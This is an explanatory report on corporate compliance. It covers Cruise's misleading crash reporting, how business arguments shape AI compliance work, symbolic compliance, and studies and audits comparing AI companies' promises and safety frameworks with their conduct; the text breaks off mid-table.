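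The law firm Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It also found that Cruise's leaders had misunderstood what they owed the government and the public. Senior staff had spent the night trying to correct news stories that blamed Cruise for the first collision, and one wrote that the company was "under siege". When NHTSA decided to open an investigation, Cruise's staff prepared talking points that questioned the agency's motives. Quinn Emanuel recommended that Cruise treat regulators as partners and train employees in a new corporate culture.

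Judged against the table at the start of this section, the report has good evidence of what was written and what people said. NHTSA's instructions were clear, and employees repeatedly said that the video would speak for itself. But the report's conclusions don't cover what employees thought would happen to a colleague who insisted on telling the regulators, so it is hard to say whether people stayed silent because they feared the consequences or because it didn't occur to them to speak.

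### What it cost Cruise

The DMV suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars on 24 October 2023, partly because Cruise had failed to disclose information. Cruise then paused driverless operations everywhere and recalled the software in 950 vehicles. Eleven employees involved in the briefings left, and in December the company cut 24% of its staff.

Cruise's three fines were small by comparison, adding up to about $2.1 million. Cruise offered the Public Utilities Commission $75,000 when, as Fortune (2024) reported, it could have faced a fine of $1.5 million, and they settled for $112,500 in June 2024. That September, NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million over the incomplete reports. In November, Cruise accepted a criminal fine of $500,000, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Under a three-year agreement, prosecutors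 would hold back the charge as long as Cruise cooperated, set up a safety compliance programme and reported on it every year.

GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the time and money needed to expand and growing competition. The reporting failures also contributed, because Cruise had shelved its expansion plans after the suspension.

The prosecutors and the law firm reached different conclusions about intent. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that employees had set out to mislead regulators, and pointed out that Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video within hours. Ten months later, Cruise admitted providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence NHTSA's investigation. Quinn Emanuel's clients were Cruise and GM, and it interviewed no regulators. But a company may accept a charge to avoid a trial, so the admission doesn't show what individual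 employees were thinking.

Normalisation requires that people no longer notice they are breaking a rule. If some of Cruise's employees deliberately hid that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian, they must have noticed, so normalisation would not explain why they hid it.

### How to tell whether culture was the cause

Culture is easy to blame after a failure because investigators who look for bad attitudes will usually find some, and they rarely look for the same attitudes at companies where nothing went wrong. In notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, the engineer Dan Luu argues that the conduct criticised in the report is normal in the technology industry, and that Cruise was probably more open than most large technology companies would have been. This is Luu's opinion, and he has no comparable investigations of other companies to support it. If Luu is right, the cause was either a culture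 that the whole industry shares or the particular circumstances of that night, rather than an attitude peculiar to Cruise.

Several of those circumstances, rather than culture, could explain part of the outcome. The faulty connection explains why NHTSA and perhaps the DMV didn't see the dragging, and at the meeting with the city, officials who saw it asked about it. The paralegal's ignorance explains the first draft of the report. Some employees also believed that NHTSA wanted a description of the collision only. None of this fully explains why a lawyer who knew that the car had moved again edited the report without adding that fact, or why nobody corrected the record for weeks.

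Comparing Cruise's earlier crash reports with the recordings from the cars would be a better test of whether the October omission was a habit than relying on anyone's recollections. If the earlier reports fully described what the cars did after each collision, the omission was a one-off, probably caused by panic over the news coverage. If they regularly left such details out, it was a habit. The phrase "our usual practice" suggests a habit, but its author wrote it after the suspension and had a reason to make the omission sound routine.

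The hiring company still has time before its high-risk duties start, so its managers could test the rival explanations by changing one thing at a time.

| Rival explanation for the missing bias tests | What to change | What would happen if the explanation is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The rule doesn't fit the work | Shorten the test from two weeks to two days | Teams run it without further pressure |
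| Bonuses reward only the launch date | Make the bonus depend on the test too | Testing starts with the next release |
| Staff don't know about the rule | Explain it once to everybody | Testing starts after the explanation |
| One manager dislikes testing | Nothing, until that manager leaves | The shortcut ends when the manager goes |

If any one of these changes is enough to get the tests done, culture was not what prevented them. If teams under a new manager still skip a two-day test that they know about and would earn bonuses for running, culture becomes a much better explanation. That explanation would still need direct evidence, such as matching predictions from employees or new recruits who start skipping the test within weeks, because otherwise "culture" would only mean whatever the other explanations don't account for.

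Companies tend to make several changes at once. Cruise replaced senior leaders, cut staff and revised its procedures within a few months, so even if its reporting had been perfect afterwards, nobody could have told which change had worked. Causes can also follow one another, as when a bonus leads to the first skipped test and the habit of skipping tests outlasts the bonus. A company that wants to know whether this has happened should ask its employees what they expect, and keep their answers, before anything goes wrong.

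## How the business case for compliance shapes what gets done

Someone who wants the hiring company to resume its skipped bias tests has to persuade busy colleagues. They will probably make a business case that testing avoids a fine, improves the rankings, prevents a scandal or wins a customer. The commercial terms people use to argue for compliance are its business framing. Each argument supports some legal duties well and others badly, so a company that hears only one will tend to do only the work that argument supports.

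At the hiring company, the common framings would play out roughly as follows.

| Framing | Who tends to use it | What moves up the backlog | What stays behind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burden | Developers near a deadline, firms asking for more time | The cheapest document that will pass | Anything that takes real engineering time |
| Protection against fines | Lawyers, compliance staff | Duties with a clear text that an authority can check, such as the technical file | Harms the law doesn't mention, and voluntary tests that might produce awkward evidence |
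| Product quality | Product managers, engineers | Logging, accuracy, robustness | Faults that affect few applicants, and paperwork |
| Response to a scandal | Senior managers, press officers | A quick fix for whatever was in the news | The cause of the fault, and faults nobody has reported |
| Sales advantage | Founders, sales staff | Certificates and answers to customers' questionnaires | Whatever matters only to applicants, who buy nothing |

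Seeing compliance as a burden, unlike the other views, gives organisations a reason to do as little as possible. It is also a common starting point. Before their workshop, for example, the start-up developers saw the Act's documentation duty as only paperwork.

### What persuaded product teams before the AI Act

In *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) describe in detail how people use these arguments inside companies. Between February and July 2023, a year before the AI Act entered into force, they interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies in the United States. Half of the participants worked for social media companies and half for firms that sell software to other businesses. Eighteen worked at companies with at least 80,000 employees.

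Their teams could find and measure problems, but product teams decided what to do about them. One scientist, who joined a major launch three months before release, remembered the instructions as "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think," although the company had well-defined AI guidelines and release procedures.

The most effective way to change a product team's mind was to point to the law. Thirteen participants said they set their priorities by regulatory risk, usually with advice from legal and policy colleagues. Privacy and civil rights laws had led some companies to have entire teams for documenting models or making the delivery of adverts fairer. One participant recommended bringing in the legal department as a referee, explaining that if a single lawyer says regulation requires something, "this will override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement".

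Ahlawat and colleagues say this is because the legal threat is concrete. Product managers could picture a regulator and a lawsuit, whereas they often dismissed other harms as hypothetical. A lawyer's "no" can also block a release without anyone having to weigh it against the feature's value. But the researchers didn't set out to interview lawyers, so the study can't show how often lawyers are willing to say no, or how often executives overrule them.

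Participants who had no law to point to often argued that an ethical problem made the product worse. A manager at a social media company gave the hypothetical example of racial bias in creators' earnings, which would damage customers' trust and therefore hurt the platform's growth. Some used this argument to avoid a debate about values, and others sincerely believed that ethics and quality were the same thing.

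The quality argument is weak when few users are affected. One engineer wanted to promote better local content for civic life, but the product team doubted that such a "little sliver of content" would help it reach its main goals. A legal duty can lose priority for the same reason. Suppose the hiring tool misjudges 30% of the 1,000 applicants who are returning from parental leave and 10% of the other 49,000. It then makes 5,200 mistakes, an overall error rate of 10.4%. Cutting the error rate for returning parents to 10% would remove 200 mistakes, while cutting the rate for everyone else from 10% to 9% would remove 490. A product manager who watches overall quality would start with the larger group, even though the returning parents are the ones with a possible discrimination claim.

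During a crisis, ethics teams briefly had more power. They could change a model quickly and, in one participant's words, "be more heavy-handed". Some of this work lasted. One engineer built a way to distinguish types of sensitive content for tense periods such as elections, and it grew into a broader project. Other fixes were hasty. One company set up a list of blocked words before public demonstrations of its new products, and the list broke other systems. Participants who worked on generative AI also said their companies had known about some faults before release but fixed them only after they made the news.

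Ahlawat and colleagues use the term "minimum viable ethics" for ethics work that survives only where it is tied to legal compliance, product quality or a crisis. The term is a play on "minimum viable product", the most basic version of a product that a company can release. A manager who worked on fairness said there was "virtually no way" to get the work done if it had a significant downside for the product and there was no legal risk in the near future. Another participant, whose team had moved from transparency to legal compliance, thought the team now served the company more than its users.

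Legal requirements can change, though. From December 2027, the AI Act will require transparency and human oversight for the hiring tool, so an employee in Europe will be able to use the lawyer's argument for work that the American team had to drop. Work the law doesn't require, such as helping rejected applicants improve their next application, would still need another argument.

The study is better evidence of what ethics staff tried than of why product teams agreed. Many participants said they saw little of how product teams made decisions. Ethics staff may also overrate the arguments that worked for them, because their job is to persuade others.

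### When an argument discourages the work

Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024), in *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, asked a similar question outside the technology sector as well. Between July and September 2023 they interviewed 16 practitioners at 13 companies in fields such as finance, healthcare, entertainment and manufacturing. They wanted to know what had led these companies to spend more on responsible AI, and sorted the answers into six groups:

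- outside pressure from the press, the public and customers
- regulation
- the company's finances and legal form
- a link to the company's commercial success
- company culture and individual champions
- how easy the work is.

Every participant mentioned fear of bad press, and nearly all mentioned legal compliance. Several kept a list of other companies' public failures to show reluctant colleagues.

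These pressures sometimes had the opposite effect. Five participants described real or imagined legal requirements that held responsible AI back, such as rules against collecting sensitive data. Those rules made it hard to measure whether a system treated groups differently, so one participant used pronouns as a proxy for gender. Article 4a of the EU's AI Act now deals with part of this problem. Another participant found it unclear what the rules required. A third was unsure whether responsible AI work might itself create legal risk, and warned that imposing a requirement on every system can cause confusion where it doesn't fit.

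An argument based purely on avoiding liability can count against running a bias test, because the test might find a fault and a rejected applicant's lawyer might later obtain the report. In New York City, a similar worry may have kept some employers from publishing their bias audits. The threat of fines is therefore a stronger argument for duties that an authority can easily check than for tests that nobody outside the company would notice were skipped.

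Fear of press criticism can also lead companies to hide their work on responsible AI, as one participant's company did. Participants disagreed about whether to do more than the law requires. Some companies did so to prepare for stricter rules or to persuade regulators that companies could regulate themselves. Another participant saw a reason to hold back, because future rules might conflict with what the company had already built.

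Seven participants saw responsible AI as a way to stand out, especially after other companies visibly cut their ethics teams. Some also found it easier to compete with larger, richer companies on responsibility than on generative AI. But one participant pointed out that a company doesn't have to do much to "demonstrate" responsibility while nobody agrees on how much is enough.

The argument made for compliance can also change the work. One participant wanted a team to make its product more transparent, while the team wanted to collect as much data as possible. The participant argued that users who understood the product would talk to it more and so produce more data. This argument might help get an explanation screen built, but it gives the team another reason to collect personal data, which European law requires companies to keep to a minimum.

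Two of the three researchers worked for a responsible AI company, which benefits when firms take the subject seriously. Wang and colleagues also counted who mentioned each motive, which doesn't show how much any motive changed a budget.

### Developers who welcomed the checks

Kempe and Massey (2021), in *Perspectives on Regulatory Compliance in Software Engineering*, reported much more favourable views of compliance. Between October 2020 and January 2021, they interviewed 15 practitioners from 13 organisations in the United States about regulations and security standards, such as those for health data and payment cards. The study did not focus on AI. Thirteen of the 15 said their organisation's release process caught mistakes and security problems as well as checking compliance.

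Most participants described a defined compliance process as freeing. They had a general sense that the law mattered but didn't know exactly what it required, and a check before release let them design and build without fear of breaking a rule they had never heard of. All participants understood why the checks existed, though three had mixed opinions, including a manager who had once faced a list of about 300 criteria for a certificate and thought it was "overkill".

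Some of this freedom came from handing responsibility to others. A developer at a finance company was happy to let colleagues study the law and "just tell me what to do". Kempe and Massey found this attitude deeply problematic, because engineers may rely so much on the checks that they stop feeling responsible. At the hiring company, leaving the law to colleagues would work only if the compliance department knew enough about the scoring model to ask for the right bias test.

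Kempe and Massey also concluded that participants generally saw compliance as an investment. Kempe's doctoral dissertation, *Regulatory Compliance within the Software Industry* (2024), analyses the same interviews in more detail and is more cautious. Seven of the 15 participants said their organisation regarded compliance as an investment and committed time, staff and money to it. Others agreed it was an investment but stressed the drawbacks of its cost.

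Several things could explain why these developers sound so different from the ethics staff two years later:

- **Sector.** Healthcare and finance have long been regulated, but only five of the 15 worked in them. Six worked at technology companies, and some of those praised the checks too, so sector explains part of the difference at most.
- **Settled rules.** The main American laws on health data, financial data and children's privacy were more than 20 years old by the time of the interviews. The developers knew what kind of check to expect, whereas the start-up team that ranked its AI Act duties in 2025 did not yet have an official documentation form.
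- **Maturity.** Many of Kempe and Massey's participants judged a process that already worked. A company that is still building one pays most of the costs before it sees any benefit. One participant's company had set up its compliance team only after a big regulatory change and a serious mistake.
- **Who answered.** Six of the 15 were data or privacy engineers, whose job includes interpreting requirements for others. Ahlawat's participants spent much of their time trying to change product teams' minds.
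- **How they answered.** Kempe and Massey noticed that people sometimes talked as if a regulator were listening. They had also recruited mostly through professional contacts.

How settled the rules are probably matters most. In both studies, companies did the work that somebody could state as a definite requirement and check before release. Interviewing the same developers about an old duty and a new one would test this better. If they call their data protection review freeing and their AI Act file a burden, the difference comes from how settled the rules are, but if they like or dislike both, it comes from the company or the person.

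### What customers' demands produce

The sales argument for compliance was strongest where companies couldn't do business without it. Seven of Kempe and Massey's 15 participants said this was true of certificates or laws in their markets. One explained that a technology supplier can't sell to American healthcare providers without complying with HIPAA, the national health privacy law, and that the company could compare the cost of complying with a market worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

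Kempe describes how customers' demands determine which duties a company works on. A maker of call-centre software had to comply with European data protection law quickly, because customers in Europe would not otherwise have used its product. It built what those customers needed, a way to retrieve or delete all the data about a particular person.

Other companies used contracts to limit their share of the work. A marketing software company told customers not to put regulated health or financial data into its product. A manager at a small firm estimated that securing a web tool could cost as much as the rest of its development, and preferred contracts that made customers responsible for its security in daily use. The hiring company couldn't hand over its main AI Act duties this way, because the law assigns them to the provider.

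Some organisations with few resources waited to meet a new legal requirement until a customer raised it, and sometimes charged a fee for doing so. This is a reasonable way for a small firm to save money, but the timing of compliance then depends on the customer's budget. If no employer asks a company selling AI hiring tools about bias, the company has no sales reason to test for it.

Even a customer that demands compliance may get only documents. In 2022, Kempe surveyed 41 people in the software industry, and one described a start-up working towards certification for a large pharmaceutical company. The team was filling in several spreadsheets of more than 300 rows each, then "updating our policies (or simply writing policies) to comply". A policy written just to fill in a row may describe something the team has never done.

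Hacker and colleagues heard that buyers of AI products had begun to question their suppliers by 2025. But a supplier could answer those questions without running a test. From December 2027, employers will have their own duties as users of high-risk hiring tools, which will give them more reason to ask for proof. A buyer who wanted more than a signed statement could ask for the bias test results for the current version of the model, the date of the test and what the supplier changed afterwards.

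### How a company ends up with paperwork alone

Sociologists use the term "decoupling" for a lasting gap between a company's stated policy and its daily practice. In the classic account, *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations adopt formal structures such as departments and procedures partly because society expects them to. These structures bring legitimacy and resources even if they don't help with the work. When they get in the way, the organisation can keep them but loosen their connection to the work. No-smoking signs, for instance, can protect an organisation from an accusation of negligence even if nobody enforces them.

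Meyer and Rowan expected this to happen more where outsiders find it hard to judge what an organisation produces. An employer can quickly check whether the hiring tool's calendar link works. Judging whether the rankings are fair is much harder, because the employer never sees how the rejected applicants would have done in the job. Buyers and authorities therefore look at certificates and procedures, and a company under pressure can supply those first.

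Symbolic compliance is a form of decoupling in which a company produces the documents and roles that a law requires without changing the product or the decisions about it. The idea comes largely from Lauren Edelman's research on American employment discrimination law, which Ahlawat and colleagues summarise. The law did not define discrimination precisely, so employers worked out for themselves what compliance meant. The structures they set up were partly ceremonial and weakened the law's protection.

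Waldman (2020), in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, found the same process in privacy law through interviews with engineers, privacy professionals and executives at companies that sell compliance products. According to Waldman, people mistake trainings, audits and paper trails for actual protection. In Axios' *The privacy smokescreen* (2019), legal experts argue that the law makes this possible by leaving much of the enforcement to the companies it regulates.

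Applied to the hiring company, the process could go like this:

1. **The law leaves a term open.** Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers to reduce risks until those that remain are acceptable, but gives no number for how much worse a tool may treat one group of applicants.
2. **The company fills the gap.** Its lawyers and consultants design a risk form and a committee that signs it.
3. **Others copy the solution.** Consultants sell the form to competitors, and soon every careful company has one.
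4. **The procedure becomes the proof.** A judge first mentions the form, later treats it as relevant, and finally accepts it as showing that the company complied.

By the last step, companies have in effect decided what the law requires of them, which Edelman and Waldman call "legal endogeneity". Nobody yet knows whether this will happen with the AI Act, because its high-risk duties haven't started and no court has been able to apply them. The Act leaves room for it, because the hiring company assesses its own tool and can rely on technical standards. The Act also offers some protection. Authorities can order a company to correct or withdraw a tool, and some duties are hard to fake, such as providing a working button that lets a recruiter override a score.

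A business framing can lead to symbolic compliance because the aim becomes satisfying a particular person, and the work tends to stop once that person is satisfied. If the hiring company tests its new model to satisfy an auditor, it might file a report showing that the model ranks applicants over 55 too low, then release the model anyway. One of Ahlawat's participants had added a fairness measure to their company's testing platform and found that "having people take action on it is another" matter.

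Failing to act on a bias test's result can be harder to notice than skipping the test. A skipped test stays in the backlog, where somebody may ask about it, but one that was run counts as done even if nobody acts on the result, and the company can show it to buyers.

### When procedures gain force

An interviewer for TeachPrivacy, which sells privacy training, agreed with much of Waldman's criticism but told readers that many privacy laws and programmes are "generally a good thing". A training company has a commercial reason to think so, but there is some independent evidence that procedures can start out weak and become stronger.

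Some of Ahlawat's participants introduced release reviews that were optional at first. One remembered "banging on virtual doors" to get product teams to take part. The reviews later became mandatory with senior leaders' support, and by then the ethics staff knew how to run them and the product teams were used to them. Where reviews were routine, teams had to think about possible harms in advance. Some participants also said senior leaders read the documents closely and flagged data that looked cherry-picked.

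Two of Wang's participants thought that even a show of responsibility by a company could lead to real work. If a chief executive has announced that the company tests its hiring tool for bias, an employee can ask for two weeks to do the testing. Wang and colleagues add that this depends on the public not rewarding empty statements or punishing companies for honest attempts that fail.

Documentation can help later even if the people writing it see no use for it. Ahlawat's participants often found that nobody fully understood an older model because its developers had left. An inventory of models and their data made it easier to locate problems. If the hiring company records which data trained each version of its tool, it can later trace why a version disadvantaged older applicants, even if it kept the record only to satisfy the law.

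Most of these cases are successes. Nobody counted how many optional reviews stayed optional or disappeared, and some of Ahlawat's participants lost their jobs in layoffs before or after the interviews. In the cases that worked, someone senior had made the review compulsory and someone with influence over the release read the result, neither of which a company achieves by only improving its form.

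Ahlawat and colleagues suggest measuring how often a team approves an update even though a bias measure exceeds its threshold. Suppose the hiring company tests 12 updates a year, and four fail in each of the first two years. If it releases all four unchanged in the first year, its test is symbolic. If it releases one unchanged in the second year and repairs the other three, the test has started to affect the product. The company would also have to keep the threshold the same, because raising it could reduce the number of failures without helping applicants.

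## Whether better attitudes lead to better compliance

When managers release an applicant-screening model that has failed its bias test, they may not care enough about the result. Companies often try to change such attitudes with a speech from the chief executive, a training day or a code of ethics. This helps applicants only if the new attitudes lead to changes in the product.

### From an attitude to an applicant

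At the hiring company, several things have to happen between a change of attitude and a fairer result for an applicant.

| Step | What it means at the hiring company | How a researcher could measure it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attitude | The product manager believes that bias tests matter | Questionnaire |
| Intention | The manager plans to test the next model before release | Questions about future choices, or the release plan |
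| Practice | The team runs the test | Test logs |
| Product | The team repairs the fault that the test found | An outsider's test of the released model |
| Harm avoided | Parents returning from leave get interviews they would have missed | Shortlists and hiring records |

The effect of better attitudes can shrink at every step between a training day and the outcome for applicants. Suppose the training convinces 20 product managers that bias tests matter. If 60% of them plan a test, 60% of those run it, 60% of those fix the fault, and 60% of the fixes help an applicant, the training has improved outcomes in only two or three of the 20 cases. The percentages are invented, but they show how staff survey results could improve a lot while outcomes for applicants improve very little.

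A company can also change what people do without first changing their attitudes. A release gate makes a team run a required test whatever the team thinks of it. In the password experiments, a sentence in the task description changed what freelancers built, though the researchers did not try to change their opinions.

Researchers studying responsible AI mostly ask people about the early steps between attitudes and compliance. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and 28 used surveys. Three involved observing practitioners at work, and two used controlled experiments.

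### Developers who read a code of ethics

Only an experiment that randomly assigns who receives an appeal to ethics can show directly whether the appeal changes anything. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, ran such an experiment on the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body. The participants were 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience.

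Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version of the code. Everyone then read 11 scenarios, on matters such as collecting user data or being honest with a customer, and for each chose one of two actions or "unsure".

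The code made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. The paper reports counts but no effect sizes. Among the professionals, the share choosing a given action differed between the two groups by about eight percentage points on average, and chance alone would produce a gap of about seven points in groups of this size. The largest gap, 21 points, came in a scenario about intellectual property, but one gap that large among 11 comparisons is not very surprising.

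With about 50 professionals in each group, the experiment was likely to detect only gaps of roughly 27 percentage points or more. Its results make a large effect unlikely, but it could easily have missed the effect of a code that changed one decision in ten. The comparison group had also read about strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared a specific code with a general appeal and can't show how either compares with no appeal.

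One scenario resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars ran cleanly only when their software detected an official test. Judging by the counts, 42 of the 105 professionals would have built test-evading software, 43% of those who saw the code of ethics and 38% of those who didn't. Yet 100 of the 105 said that ethical behaviour was definitely or probably important for success in an organisation. So at least 37 people held that opinion and still chose to cheat the test. Their intentions differed from their stated attitudes even without a deadline or bonus to influence them.

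News of a real case may work better than principles. When the researchers asked afterwards whether students had recognised any news stories, 19 mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, and none of them would have built the software. Of the other 44 students, 12 would have. This was not a randomised comparison, though, and students who follow such news may already have been more careful.

### Managers who read about AI rules

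A larger experiment used the law instead of ethics. Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2024), in *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, showed American managers short texts about AI regulation, then asked about their concerns and plans. The journal first published the article online in 2022. The same four researchers had reported detailed results in an earlier working paper, Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019), in *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms’ Behavior?*

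The 1,245 managers worked in healthcare, transport or retail, at businesses with at least 50 employees. Four groups each read about a different kind of regulation. A fifth, the comparison group, read that managers would need to think about transparency, bias, safety and privacy, with no mention of regulation.

The managers then gave the number of business processes in which they would use AI the following year (3.4 on average) and rated the importance of several ethical issues. The table shows the effect of each text compared with the fifth group. Effects on concern are in standard deviations, and an asterisk marks those that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

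| Text about | Planned AI uses | Concern for safety | Concern for privacy | Concern about bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A proposed general AI law | −0.55* | 0.24* | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| The industry's own regulator | −0.39 | 0.30* | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Existing law, such as negligence and discrimination | −0.62* | 0.25* | 0.22* | 0.01 |
| Data privacy law | −0.44* | 0.19* | 0.23* | 0.13 |

An effect of 0.24 would move a typical manager from the middle of a group of similar managers to about the 59th percentile. The change is modest, but it took only one paragraph to produce. The fall of 0.55 in planned uses is about 16% of the average. The abstract of the published article also lists bias among the concerns that rose, but in the working paper only the text about the industry's regulator raised concern about bias, and only at a weaker level of significance.

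Information about the law can change what managers say they care about. The experiment doesn't show that greater concern changed their plans, because the same text could have affected both separately. A manager might plan fewer uses of AI out of fear of legal costs, without caring any more about safety. The text about the industry's regulator had the largest effect on concern for safety and the smallest on plans, the opposite of what one would expect if concern shaped the plans. However, the differences between the four texts are small enough to be due to chance.

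Using less AI is also different from complying. A manager who cuts from four AI systems to three has fewer duties, but may neglect all of them. Reading the text about a general law led managers to raise strategy's share of a hypothetical AI budget by about three percentage points, from an average of 14.6%. The share for training existing staff fell by about 2.3 points, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker. In Europe, where companies must support their staff's AI literacy, less training could make compliance worse.

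Planned uses fell mainly at firms with yearly revenue below $10 million. The researchers' Brookings summary, *How does information about AI regulation affect managers’ choices?*, attributes this to smaller firms' tighter resources and acknowledges that the findings concern intentions, not behaviour.

The sample was also somewhat odd. In August 2019, 74% of these managers said their workplace already used natural language processing, software that handles human language. According to the survey's introduction, 47% of companies had any AI capability. Many respondents probably read the question loosely, so the numbers of AI uses they planned may be imprecise too.

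### What AI companies promised and what they did

Neither experiment tracked participants' behaviour at work. Audits of AI companies look for evidence that a company met a public promise or legal duty, but they don't measure what anyone there believes.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined 16 companies that had made eight commitments to the American government, most of them in 2023. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company lets outsiders try to break its models, and searched the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024.

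| Measure | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Average of all 16 companies | 53% |
| Highest (OpenAI) | 83% |
| Lowest (Apple) | 13% |
| Average for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model | 17% |

The companies had signed nearly the same text, so the promise can't explain why one scored six times as high as another. A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe how it guards its model weights. Some companies develop few models of their own. Apple signed only in July 2024, which left it five months to produce evidence. The audit also has no measurements from before the promise, so a company that had tested its models for years scored the same as one that started because of its promise to the White House.

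Since 2 August 2025, the AI Act has required companies that release a new general-purpose AI model to publish a summary of the content they trained it on. The official template is six pages long. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for these summaries and had found five by 12 January 2026. None came from a major provider, although many major providers had released updated models since the requirement took effect.

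Enforcement of this duty began in August 2026, and models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027. Some providers may therefore have considered their updated models exempt, and others may have been waiting for enforcement. The largest AI developers have lawyers who know the Act and staff who can complete the paperwork, so ignorance and lack of resources are poor explanations for not complying. A new count would show whether compliance has changed since enforcement began.

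The largest developers also write their own rules. These "safety frameworks" describe how a company tests for catastrophic risks, such as help with building weapons, and what it will do if it finds them. They vary in how much they promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them on 65 criteria and calculated that a company adopting every good practice already found among its peers would score 54%, three times the median. The scores don't measure whether companies keep their promises.

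The promises also change, which makes conduct harder to audit. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions of these frameworks. Of the existing commitments that changed materially, 75% became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. Developers also added 173 commitments, and if these count as changes, that share falls to slightly under half.

Many of the changes were hard to notice. Where a developer published an account of its revision, a reader relying on that account alone would have missed 64% of the material changes, or 30% if a vague mention of the topic counts as disclosure. On the stricter count, the reader would have missed 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the strengthenings. Google DeepMind, for example, removed a numerical example ("2x") from a threshold for AI that speeds up research, while its announcement said that it had "sharpened" its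 capability levels.

A company can close the gap between what it promises and what it does by promising less, and an auditor who reads only the latest version will see no gap. Zhu doesn't conclude that anyone meant to hide the changes, since the people who describe them may just be proud of what they added. Claude models did much of the coding, using a codebook that Zhu wrote, and no other person independently checked it. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the study. The exact percentages depend on these choices, although two other Claude models gave similar results on a sample.

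A California law doesn't seem to have made revisions to safety frameworks easier to follow so far. Since January 2026, it has required large developers to publish a safety framework, comply with it, and justify material changes within 30 days. Developers' accounts failed to identify 60% of the changes in three revisions before that date and 67% in five revisions after it. Eight revisions are too few to show whether the law had any effect.

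The clearest public dispute about whether a developer has followed its own framework concerns OpenAI. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports an allegation by the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog. In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework under which it would assign each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of human control. The watchdog says OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. OpenAI is confident that it complies with the law and points to evaluations it published under a different internal framework, which the Midas Project says leaves out loss of control. No authority had ruled on the allegation when the article appeared in September.

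Outsiders can rarely settle such disputes, because they see only what companies publish. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outside assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks are still limited because most frameworks are recent, little information is public, and no standard external audit exists. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI labs have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. If the auditors publish what they find, researchers could for the first time compare the labs' statements with their conduct using more than the labs' own documents. But an auditor whom a lab selects and pays might have reasons to be lenient.

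### Pulp mills, competition law and workplace safety

Researchers have measured conduct in older industries for much longer. In *Shades of Green* (2003), Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton studied 14 pulp and paper mills in Australia, New Zealand, Canada and the United States. They compared each mill's pollution with its managers' style, which ranged from reluctant compliance to strong commitment to the environment.

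Over about three decades, tighter regulation brought large improvements at the mills and narrowed the differences between them. Regulation did not cause the remaining differences. Mills with more committed managers tended to pollute less, as did mills under pressure from local communities and activists, though the cost of cleaner equipment limited how much any mill would cut its pollution. In this industry, the law seems to have produced most of the improvement, and attitudes may have produced some of the rest.

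Fourteen mills are a small sample, and managers whose owners had already paid for cleaner equipment may have found it easier to sound committed. The result probably applies only partly to AI. A mill's pollution is measurable, and its neighbours can often see or smell it. The hiring tool's faults are spread over thousands of applicants who never meet, so the people it harms put much less pressure on its maker.

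Competition and consumer law is closer to the AI case because breaches are hard to see from outside. In *Corporate Compliance Systems* (2009), Parker and Nielsen used a survey of 999 large Australian businesses to ask whether formal systems, such as compliance manuals and training, make any difference. Businesses with more of these systems reported managing compliance somewhat better in practice. Managers' commitment to compliance, their oversight and the company's resources also mattered.

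This supports the view that attitudes and systems work together, and a hiring company could reasonably expect the same. But the businesses described their own conduct, so the survey can't show how often they broke the law.

Research on workplace safety has the advantage of counting injuries. "Safety climate" means employees' shared impression of how much safety really matters at their workplace, which is close to the compliance culture that an outsider might look for at the hiring company. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009) combined 90 studies and found that workers' knowledge and motivation had the strongest links with safe behaviour, and that the work group's safety climate had the strongest link with accidents and injuries.

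Beus, Payne and colleagues found in *Safety Climate and Injuries* (2010) that injuries predicted an organisation's later safety climate better than the climate predicted later injuries. Part of the link between climate and injuries therefore arises because people who have seen colleagues get hurt conclude that their employer doesn't care about safety. Workers' perception of management's commitment predicted injuries more reliably than any other part of safety climate.

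The link between attitudes and compliance is probably weaker for AI products. A worker who ignores a safety rule may lose a finger, but a developer who skips a bias test isn't hurt and may never hear about the applicants it would have helped. Without such reminders, a good attitude is harder to sustain. The finding about perceived management commitment seems more likely to apply, because developers, like factory workers, watch what their managers do when a deadline is near.

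### What else could explain the link

None of these studies measured every step from a change in attitude to a harm prevented. The table shows which steps each study measured and where its evidence on conduct came from.

| Study | Steps measured | Evidence on conduct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| McNamara and colleagues | Intention | None |
| Cuéllar and colleagues | Attitude, intention | None |
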